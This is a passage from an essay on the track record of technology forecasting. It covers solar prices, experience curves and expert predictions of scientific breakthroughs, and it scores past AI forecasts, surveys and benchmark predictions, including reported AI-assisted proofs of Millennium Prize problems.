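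By 2024, Chinese factories were selling solar modules for about 10 cents a watt, or 7 to 8 cents in 2013 dollars. Factory prices in China may be lower than the world average that Farmer and Lafond used, but prices clearly fell faster than their median forecast. They were still within the forecast range.

Farmer and Lafond had less success when they extrapolated solar energy use. The trend suggested that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. In 2024 it supplied about 7% of electricity, and electricity is only part of energy use. They had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend. Experts at the International Energy Agency forecast too little solar. Even their scenario with a lot of renewable energy had solar panels supplying only 16% of electricity by 2050, and solar had almost reached half that share by 2024.

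### Does time or production drive the cost?

Moore's law forecasts a technology's cost from the date. Wright's law, an older rule, instead uses the total number of units ever made. Theodore Wright noticed in the 1930s that the cost of building aeroplanes fell by a fixed percentage each time that total doubled. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) compared the two rules on 51 technologies.

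The two rules gave nearly the same forecasts, and when one made a large error the other usually did too. This is because total production tends to grow at a steady exponential rate, so forecasting from production is much like forecasting from the date. In the solar data, total production grew by 0.318 a year in log terms, and each unit of that growth lowered the log of the price by 0.38. Multiplying these gives a fall in the log price of 0.121 a year, which matches the rate in the price data. Wright's law did slightly better overall, but the researchers gave it the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster wouldn't have.

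Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If solar production kept growing at its old rate for ten years, both would predict a price of about 30% of today's. If its growth rate halved, Wright's law would predict about 55%, while Moore's law would still predict 30%. So Wright's law is more useful to a government deciding whether to subsidise a technology, provided that increased production causes the fall in cost. Falling costs probably also cause some of the increase in production, because people buy more of something when it gets cheaper.

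Either rule seems to forecast better than experts do. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) examined past forecasts of what six energy technologies would cost in 2019. The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But nearly all forecasts of both kinds were too pessimistic. The researchers suggested that government policies and market changes had sped up progress across the energy sector. Experts' ranges for 2030 were also generally narrower than the models', which fits Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people are too sure of their estimates.

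### A steady trend is different from a known path

In 2003, the roadmap's contributors forecast how fine the wires on a chip would be in 2018 to within about 5%, although they didn't know how anyone would make them. Farmer and Lafond's model includes no information about engineering. People can therefore forecast a trend well without knowing which inventions will sustain it. Popper's argument doesn't rule out such forecasts, because they predict the rate of progress without describing any future idea.

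A trend can be steady even when inventions arrive irregularly, because many different improvements contribute to it. By the late 1970s, engineers could no longer add components to chips through cleverer design, but they kept adding them by making finer lines and larger chips. When extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography was late, they printed the same pattern in several steps. Sales also helped sustain the trend, because cheaper chips attracted more buyers, whose spending paid for research into the next generation.

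Past data also give little warning that a trend is about to end. Clock speeds had risen as reliably as transistor counts, and a forecaster could not have told from the data up to 2003 which of the two was about to stop. Predicting that it would be clock speeds required understanding how transistors leak current. Fusion also improved steadily until governments stopped paying for bigger machines. Knowing how a technology works therefore still helps forecasters who extrapolate trends, mainly by letting them spot limits that could stop a trend.

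Trend extrapolation also requires past measurements. Nobody could have used it to predict when the first transistor would be invented, because there were no earlier transistors whose cost or size could be tracked. Even a correct forecast of a trend doesn't show when a particular product will become possible. In his 1965 article, Moore also predicted home computers and personal portable communications equipment. He was right about both but gave no dates. To date the home computer, for example, he would have needed to know how many components a useful one required. Forecasters who extrapolate trends in AI have a similar problem.

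## Can anyone forecast a conceptual breakthrough?

When a technology depends on an idea nobody has had yet, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, and if Popper was right, nobody can describe the idea in advance. People can still guess whether and when someone will have it, and several eminent scientists have put such guesses on record.

### Rutherford, Wright and Hilbert

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read the report in the next day's Times. In *Leo Szilard: His Version of the Facts* (1978), he recalls realising soon afterwards, as he crossed a street, that a nuclear reaction could keep itself going if some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He applied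 for a patent on the chain reaction in 1934.

Rutherford was right about the method he knew. Physicists in his laboratory fired protons at nuclei, but nearly all of them missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. He wrongly assumed that other methods would fail too.

Szilard's idea was also incomplete, because he didn't know which element would work. He tried several without success, and in December 1938 he told the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that there was no longer any reason to keep it. That month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium, and physicists soon confirmed that each split releases more neutrons. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech.

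In a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, Wilbur Wright confessed that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. Their glider that summer had produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. They built a small wind tunnel that autumn, measured lift for themselves, and flew in December 1903. Few people knew more about the problem than Wilbur, but his forecast was too long by a factor of more than 20.

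The German mathematician David Hilbert ranked three unsolved problems by difficulty in a lecture around 1920, according to Constance Reid's biography *Hilbert* (1970). Mathematicians solved them in the opposite order.

| Problem | Hilbert's forecast | Solved | Wait from 1920 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are distributed | Within his own lifetime | 2026 | 106 years |
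| Fermat's last theorem | Within the lifetime of the youngest listeners | 1994 | 74 years |
| Whether 2 to the power √2 is transcendental (not the solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients) | After everyone in the room had died | 1930 | 10 years |

Hilbert died in 1943. A listener who was 20 at the lecture would have been 94 when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, so even the middle forecast was barely right. One of the leading mathematicians of his time could not tell which problem would take ten years and which would take a hundred. The lecture doesn't prove that he forecast worse than chance, because a random ordering of three problems will be exactly reversed one time in six.

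These stories are a selected sample. People repeat Rutherford's remark because he turned out to be wrong, and nobody collects the remarks of physicists who correctly dismissed other ideas. Many people who experimented with gliders around 1901 must have been discouraged, but people remember Wilbur Wright's discouragement because he later succeeded. Correct forecasts are selected in the same way. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction. To tell whether that was skill or luck, someone would have to check the dates in all the other novels about the future.

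### How long do conjectures last?

Mathematics offers a less selective record, because mathematicians write down when they pose a problem and when they solve it. For *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, including those still open. It took about 100 years for half of the conjectures to be resolved. The waits roughly fit a constant hazard, which means that a conjecture open for a century is about as likely to be solved in the next year as a new one.

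This sample is biased too, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Conjectures settled within a month rarely get a name or an encyclopedia entry, so the typical wait for all conjectures must be much shorter. The figure is more useful for problems that are already famous.

The seven Millennium Prize Problems are a good test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in advance, in 2000, and offered $1 million for the solution to each. If famous problems have a half-life of 100 years, mathematicians should solve about 16% of them in 25 years, or 1.1 of the seven. By 2025 they had solved one, the Poincaré conjecture.

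### What the experts expected in 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks experts for probabilities about the future of AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, it asked how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists, and people from industry and think tanks. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The 58 superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, gave similar answers, and so did about 1,000 members of the public.

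The experts disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. A quarter of them gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the most confident tenth gave at least 95%, while the least confident tenth gave no more than 10%.

The doubters argued that the Millennium problems needed "deep conceptual breakthroughs", and that AI could only apply techniques people already knew. AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but one mathematician pointed out that contestants get an afternoon for problems that known methods can solve, whereas someone can spend a whole career on a Millennium problem without solving it. Some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. Others relied on the historical record of one problem solved in 25 years.

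The optimists replied that a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually suitable for training AI, and that Navier–Stokes in particular might be solvable through numerical exploration. They also gave weight to a remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within "a year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. The doubters mostly ignored his remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. One preferred the opinion of the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from producing anything serious about any of the problems.

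### When does a problem count as solved?

LEAP's question was harder to satisfy than it sounds. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, explains the rules in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The Clay Institute has to declare the problem solved, and it will do so only if:

- a qualifying outlet has published the solution
- at least two years have passed since then
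- mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

If AI only assisted, five mathematicians who specialise in the field must also agree that its contribution was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

The two-year wait made the 2027 date almost impossible, since someone would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The Clay Institute took about seven years to award the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, so even 2030 left little time.

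We can compare these forecasts with the record of famous conjectures. If six open problems each have a half-life of 100 years, the chance that someone solves at least one of them in a given year is about 4%. The table shows the chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve at least one between September 2025 and the end of each year.

| By the end of | Historical rate, any solution | Historical rate, solution at least two years old | LEAP experts' median | Mayland |
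|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 9% | 1% | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 13% | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 47% | 43% | 60% | 80% |

The median expert's figures for 2027 and 2030 are almost the same as the historical rate for any solution. Few of the experts probably did this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, someone who thought AI would make no difference to mathematics but would get some of the credit for any solution could have given the same answers.

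The experts' 10% for 2027 is too high for anyone who applied the two-year rule, so many of them probably answered the simpler question of whether AI would find a proof by then. Mayland says more generally that if a question isn't well defined, 100 people may forecast 100 different questions.

### Two proofs in three months

On 8 September 2026, a year after the survey, OpenAI announced that an internal AI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wanted to know for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that such a flow can develop a singularity, a point where the solution stops being smooth, in a finite time. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check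 every step.

Even the people who ran the model were surprised that it solved a Millennium problem. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had settled two of the problems, OpenAI set the model to work on all six. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." As many as 10,000 copies worked at once, exchanging 2.7 million messages. They had the Navier–Stokes proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first copies started, according to the company's account in Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*.

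The solution built on earlier work, though. The model used forcing, an approach in which an outside force drives the fluid. Scientific American reports that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach, and quotes Córdoba as saying that a full solution would be "a big surprise for us". Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems with the help of AI. In *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao describes their results as building on the same earlier work. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had adopted their method after learning of their progress, which OpenAI denied.

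By the summer of 2026, there was something like a partial path to solving the Navier–Stokes problem. On 3 September, Tao (2026) called a mainly AI-generated solution "increasingly realistic", and an AI model found one two days later.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. It was written entirely in Lean and was about 17 million lines long. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran separate checks, which he describes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

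Mathematicians know that the proof works but are still finding out how. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that, at first look, it seems to draw on the full power of modern number theory, and he expects that digesting it will take some time. According to the summary in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says that he guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

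Navier–Stokes turned out to need less of a conceptual breakthrough than the doubters thought, since the model could extend an approach that people had already invented. Alpöge and Buckmaster produced a second Navier–Stokes proof in November, for a fluid with no outside force, and Tao notes that it also followed one of the routes specialists expected. Nobody can yet say how new the ideas behind the Riemann proof are.

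### What can one surprise show?

A 10% forecast isn't wrong just because the event happens. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one will happen, so anyone who looks back over a long list of such forecasts will probably find a surprise. LEAP asks many questions, and this one has attracted attention partly because of how it turned out.

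One event can still shift our trust from one forecaster to another. Suppose that in 2025 Anna gave a 10% chance that AI would find a proof by the end of 2027, and Ben gave 50%. A proof was five times as likely under Ben's forecast as under Anna's, so someone who had trusted the two equally should now be 83% confident in Ben's forecast and 17% in Anna's. A few questions on which Anna did better could reverse this. The second proof adds little evidence, because both came from the same rapid improvement in AI, and Alpöge had worked on both problems.

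Anna will probably get the better official score. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which for a single question is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Under LEAP's rules, a proof published in 2026 comes too late for the 2027 date, so the answer will be no. Anna will score 0.01 and Ben 0.25. If the question had been only whether AI would find a proof, Anna would have scored 0.81 and Ben 0.25. The rules for 2030 are easier to meet, because a journal could publish either proof by the end of 2028, which would leave the Clay Institute time to act.

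The result is much stronger evidence against the view that AI couldn't do this at all. One specialist on the panel wrote that current AI seemed unable to do creative mathematical work of this sort. About 15 months before OpenAI announced its proof, the Clay Institute's president said current AI was very far from contributing anything serious. People who thought AI would need a new architecture could still be right, because OpenAI had not released the model and outsiders couldn't examine how it worked.

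Hassabis gave the best forecast of the date. The year and a half he gave ended in July 2026, and the proof came in September, though a rival company found it. He had inside knowledge of one attempt, which Mayland treated as the most important evidence in his own forecast. But Hassabis had a commercial interest in sounding optimistic, and nobody could have known in 2025 that his remark would prove more accurate than other technology executives' promises.

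Amateur forecasters did no better than the panel. As of June 2026, Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), a question on a forecasting website, had a median date of December 2035 for an AI solution to a Millennium problem, with a 26.5% chance before 2030. Only 17 people had answered, and the rules were stricter than LEAP's in requiring the AI to work independently. Even so, the first proof appeared less than three months later.

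The two proofs are also strong evidence that the historical rate no longer applies. If each of the six problems still had a half-life of 100 years, the chance of solving two or more in the same year would have been about 1 in 1,400. Assuming a constant yearly chance of a solution worked reasonably well for famous conjectures while only people worked on them. A forecaster could not have predicted from past waiting times when that would change.

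### A test on thousands of discoveries

A single surprising result is weak evidence of how well people forecast science in general. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. They asked the models whether each advance would happen, which method would achieve it, how the models themselves would solve the problem, and when the result would appear. The main results cover advances made after each model's training data ended.

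The models were much better at recognising a method than at predicting success. The strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, picked the right method from four options 79% of the time, but was right only 49% of the time about whether an advance would happen. None of the six models scored above 53% on that second task, and answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%.

When the models had to propose a method without a list of options, they suggested plausible research that rarely matched what scientists later did. GPT-5.4's proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for how closely they matched the real method. We would expect roughly this from Popper's argument, because in the multiple-choice questions someone else had already stated the idea.

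All six models also predicted that advances would come later than they did. Their median errors ranged from four months to more than two years. For example, researchers found compounds that improved pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening fentanyl's effects on breathing. GPT-5.4 predicted this result for November 2029, but it appeared in December 2025.

Part of this lateness comes from how the researchers chose the events. The sample includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so it leaves out those that scientists hoped for but still haven't achieved. A forecaster whose dates were right on average across both groups would still look too pessimistic on the advances that had already happened. The study is therefore weak evidence that forecasts of breakthroughs are generally too late.

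People forecast 100 advances in AI research better than an older model, GPT-4o, when both had the same background information. They were right about whether an advance would happen 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the model, and their predicted dates were somewhat closer. However, they answered after the events had taken place. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but some may have half-remembered a result. Most of the advances were also ordinary published findings, which are easier to foresee than a solution to a problem that has been open for a century.

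### Early or late?

Spacecraft nearly always arrive late, so planners can make a schedule more accurate by adding time. Forecasters can't make the same correction when an advance depends on a missing idea, because such forecasts have been badly wrong in both directions. Powered flight, nuclear energy and the Navier–Stokes proof all came much sooner than leading experts expected. Fusion power is more than 50 years behind Bhabha's forecast. In April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, hoped to have an AIDS vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Trials in people began in 1987, but no vaccine has yet proved good enough for regulators to approve.

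Breakthroughs that came earlier than forecast are better known than those that came late or not at all, perhaps because a breakthrough immediately makes earlier denials look foolish. An overoptimistic forecast fails gradually, so there may never be a particular day that gives people a reason to quote it.

A constant hazard would produce large errors in both directions. If the average wait for an idea is 50 years, there is a 4% chance that it will arrive within two years, roughly as powered flight did after Wilbur Wright's forecast, and a 12% chance that it will take more than 106 years, as the Riemann hypothesis did after Hilbert's lecture. In September 2025, when LEAP's experts were answering, the historical rate implied an even chance that the Riemann hypothesis would stay open for another century, but it was settled 14 months later.

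## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

People have forecast AI for almost as long as they have forecast fusion power. There are several kinds of AI forecast, and it is easy to mistake the record of one kind for that of another. Some forecasters predict next year's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which researchers test AI systems. Others predict what AI will be able to do in several years, such as drive a taxi or prove a theorem. The most famous forecasts are about when AI will match people at everything, and nobody can fully score those yet because it hasn't happened.

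### The founders' forecasts

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. People usually date this prediction to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, traces it to 1960. He also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But Simon did say that machines would be technically capable of any work by about 1980, and they weren't. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, 300% longer than he predicted, for IBM's Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov.

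The British mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to redesign themselves would set off an explosion in science in 1978. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. In eight years, the predicted event had gone from 16 years away to 24.

Some of the best-known early forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it. The same article described a robot as able to explore the Moon alone for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Minsky was also optimistic in his own writing, but less precise. In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

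John McCarthy, who gave the field its name, had become much more careful in his forecasts by 1977. He told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, which he summed up as "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He thought AI would take between five and 500 years, a suitably wide range for a technology that depends on breakthroughs.

Ordinary researchers were more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, published a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. The poll asked when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Muehlhauser gives the results as 27% for 20 years or less, 32% for 20 to 50 years, and 42% for more than 50 years. The median answer therefore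 fell between 1992 and 2022. That was too early, but nearly three quarters of the respondents expected it to take longer than the 20 years that people now associate with their generation's forecasts.

AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that public statements tend to be more optimistic. That may be because a researcher who thinks human-level AI is a century away has little reason to announce it.

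### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet

Much of what people say about the poor record of AI forecasts comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). The paper uses a database of 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year. If a source reported many experts' views, he recorded only the median, so a poll of 67 people could have no more weight than one person's remark.

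They tested two popular theories about how people choose dates. The first is that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data didn't support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that people always predict AI will arrive in about 20 years, which the data partly supported. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert.

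Armstrong and Sotala's (2012) widely repeated conclusion that experts forecast AI no better than anyone else rested on a mistake. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016), who runs AI Impacts, reports that their spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was reached, in which "expert authority" meant that the forecast relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. A journalist who quoted an expert could therefore count as an expert, while an AI researcher who gave reasons could count as a layperson. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

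Armstrong then sorted the forecasters properly, with these results.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

Of the groups, people who had chosen to work on AGI expected it soonest, which could mean that they knew more or that optimists choose that career. AI Impacts guessed in *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) that this self-selection shifts the median forecast about two decades earlier. The cluster at 10 to 25 years remained after the correction in every group except "others", although the data are sparse.

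None of this measures accuracy, because only 15 of the 95 predicted dates had passed by 2012. All 15 of those forecasts were too early. Until human-level AI exists, that is the only kind of error we can detect, because a forecast that is far too late can't yet be shown to be wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also thought it damning that the failed forecasts had much the same horizons as the rest. But a forecast from the 1960s could only have failed by 2012 if its horizon was fairly short, so some of that similarity was inevitable.

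They gave better reasons for doubt in discussing what they called grind and insight. People can forecast grind, meaning hard work and money, fairly well, but not insight. Their example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they took its age as a hint that nobody was about to prove it. Levent Alpöge proved it with the help of Claude 14 years later.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016

In 2016 Grace and her colleagues asked researchers who had published at the two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. They got 352 replies, from about one in five of those asked. This was a much better test than collecting old quotations, because everyone answered set questions and many of the predicted dates were only a few years away.

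Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts after six and a half years. By his reckoning, the researchers had expected about nine milestones by then, and AI had reached ten. Their Brier score was 0.21 (lower is better), compared with 0.25 for answering 50% to everything. They would have scored worse if they had expected progress to take 1.5 times as long (about 0.27) or to be 1.5 times as fast (0.29), so they had judged the overall pace well.

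The researchers were less accurate about which milestones would come first. Someone who gave all 32 the same 28% chance, which is nine out of 32, would have scored 0.22. Levermore's method slightly understates the researchers' accuracy because he rounded most of their probabilities down, but correcting for this would not make them look like experts on which task AI would master next. AI progressed faster than they expected in writing and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

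Scott Alexander also admired the results at first. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), he counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. The only one outside their 90% range was AI beating the best Angry Birds players, which they had been sure would happen by then.

But these verdicts are disputable. Respondents had estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried, and outsiders can't see what a laboratory could do but hasn't. Levermore counted only public achievements, and put the true number between seven and 15. He marked the high-school history essay as not yet achieved in February 2023, while Alexander marked it as achieved that year, the year the median researcher had expected. Alexander's tables are inconsistent about whether AI had learned to transcribe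 speech as well as a person.

Changing the verdicts on a couple of milestones can shift the overall score. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the forum version of Levermore's analysis, thought AI could already explain its moves in a game, since ChatGPT had explained its chess moves to them quite well, at least until it began making impossible ones. Levermore changed his mind about this milestone and one for the game StarCraft, which together moved the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

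### The second survey

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions and 740 respondents, nearly all of them new. This time, Alexander found, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect about three such cases at most among the 32 milestones.

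Some of the milestones had already been reached when the researchers were surveyed in 2022. An AI called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected a machine good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that the survey only asked about things that hadn't happened yet. That wouldn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that Alexander's judges credited to ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. The researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

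Alexander suggests that respondents were choosing a length of time that sounded right, giving about six years to any task that seemed hard but not hopeless, whatever year it was. Someone who gave that answer in 2016 about something that happened in 2023 looks prescient, and someone who gave it in 2022 looks foolish, though both did the same thing. Between the two surveys, this habit should have moved the dates six years later, whereas forecasts of real dates should have stayed put unless researchers learned something new. The median milestone moved three years later.

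This comparison is somewhat unfair to the second group. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by mid-2023, and the scoring could only identify forecasts that were too cautious. It identified many. Researchers also predicted the order of the milestones poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. They again expected AI to achieve the Angry Birds milestone first, and it still had not done so.

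The biggest error in either survey became clear only later. The median forecast for when AI would prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. The full milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict judge might say it has not been met, but it is hard to believe that the researchers surveyed in 2016 expected such a result 40 years before their median date.

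### Driverless cars

Forecasts of driverless cars were wrong in the opposite direction. Companies made most of them, and gave dates that their investors could check.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, September 2012: ordinary people will be able to ride in driverless cars within five years | Waymo, Google's former car project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
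| Ford, August 2016: large numbers of taxis without steering wheels by 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in October 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017: driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022, and General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024 |
| Elon Musk of Tesla, April 2019: more than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

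Brin predicted five years and it took eight, about 60% longer. General Motors was about 120% late, counting to the end of 2019. These delays are similar to those of new rockets, and the companies had similar reasons to announce ambitious dates. Researchers with nothing to sell gave later dates. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median forecast for when AI would drive a truck as well as a person was 2027.

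Cars could drive themselves well most of the time long before they were usable as driverless taxis. By October 2010 Google's cars had covered 140,000 miles with a person at the wheel to take over when necessary. Removing the person was the slow part, because human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, and a car has to cope with almost everything it could meet before anyone will let it drive alone. A system that gets 80% of the tasks right on a benchmark may set a record, but a taxi that handled only 80% of junctions would be useless. Forecasters who had watched the real early progress underestimated how long it would take to deal with the rare cases.

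Skeptics' early forecasts were even less accurate. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program a computer to do. Within about six years, Google's self-driving cars were on public roads. People first underestimated how soon a car could drive itself, and then how long it would take to turn that into a service.

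### Benchmarks a year ahead

Benchmarks are better for testing forecasts because their tasks are fixed and their scores are numbers. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offered prizes to experienced forecasters for predicting the best scores AI systems would have reached on four benchmarks by the end of June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, problems from school mathematics competitions | 12.7% | About 50% |
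| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 57% | 68% |
| Recognising actions in short videos | 73% | 75% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70% | 67% |

The record on MATH was about 7% when they made their forecasts, so they expected it nearly to double. Instead it rose about sevenfold. They had forecast roughly 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought was surprisingly high, and it came three years early. The two language benchmarks went much faster than forecast, while the two on vision were close to it. The MATH result came from Minerva, a Google model announced in the last days of the contest, so if Google had waited a week the forecasters would have looked much better. The same thing happened in a larger 2022 tournament, where respondents also underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters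 get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

By 2025 forecasters were doing better. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, the group AI Digest asked 421 people to predict five benchmark scores and several other measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the results. The last column shows how many of the people who gave an 80% range had the right answer inside it.

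| Measure | At the start | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that held the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
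| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

On the five benchmarks, the forecasters' ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, almost exactly the intended rate. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects did much worse, missing more than a quarter of the time when they claimed to be 98% sure. But the 81% is only weak evidence of calibration, because everyone's range for a benchmark was checked against the same score. There were effectively five tests, not several hundred.

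The FrontierMath forecast was also less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the record from 2% to about 24%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was almost perfect because these errors nearly cancelled out.

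The revenue forecast was the least accurate in the table. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by that December the three companies were making about $6.4 billion a year. This explains only part of the error. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents were not generally sceptical of AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

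They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. They overestimated how fast public worry would grow, predicting that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

Brundage's one-year forecasts about AI in 2017 were also most accurate where he could extrapolate measured trends. They were less accurate where he had relied on a few enthusiastic experts or a sense that a field was "hot". In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), he gave himself a Brier score of 0.22.

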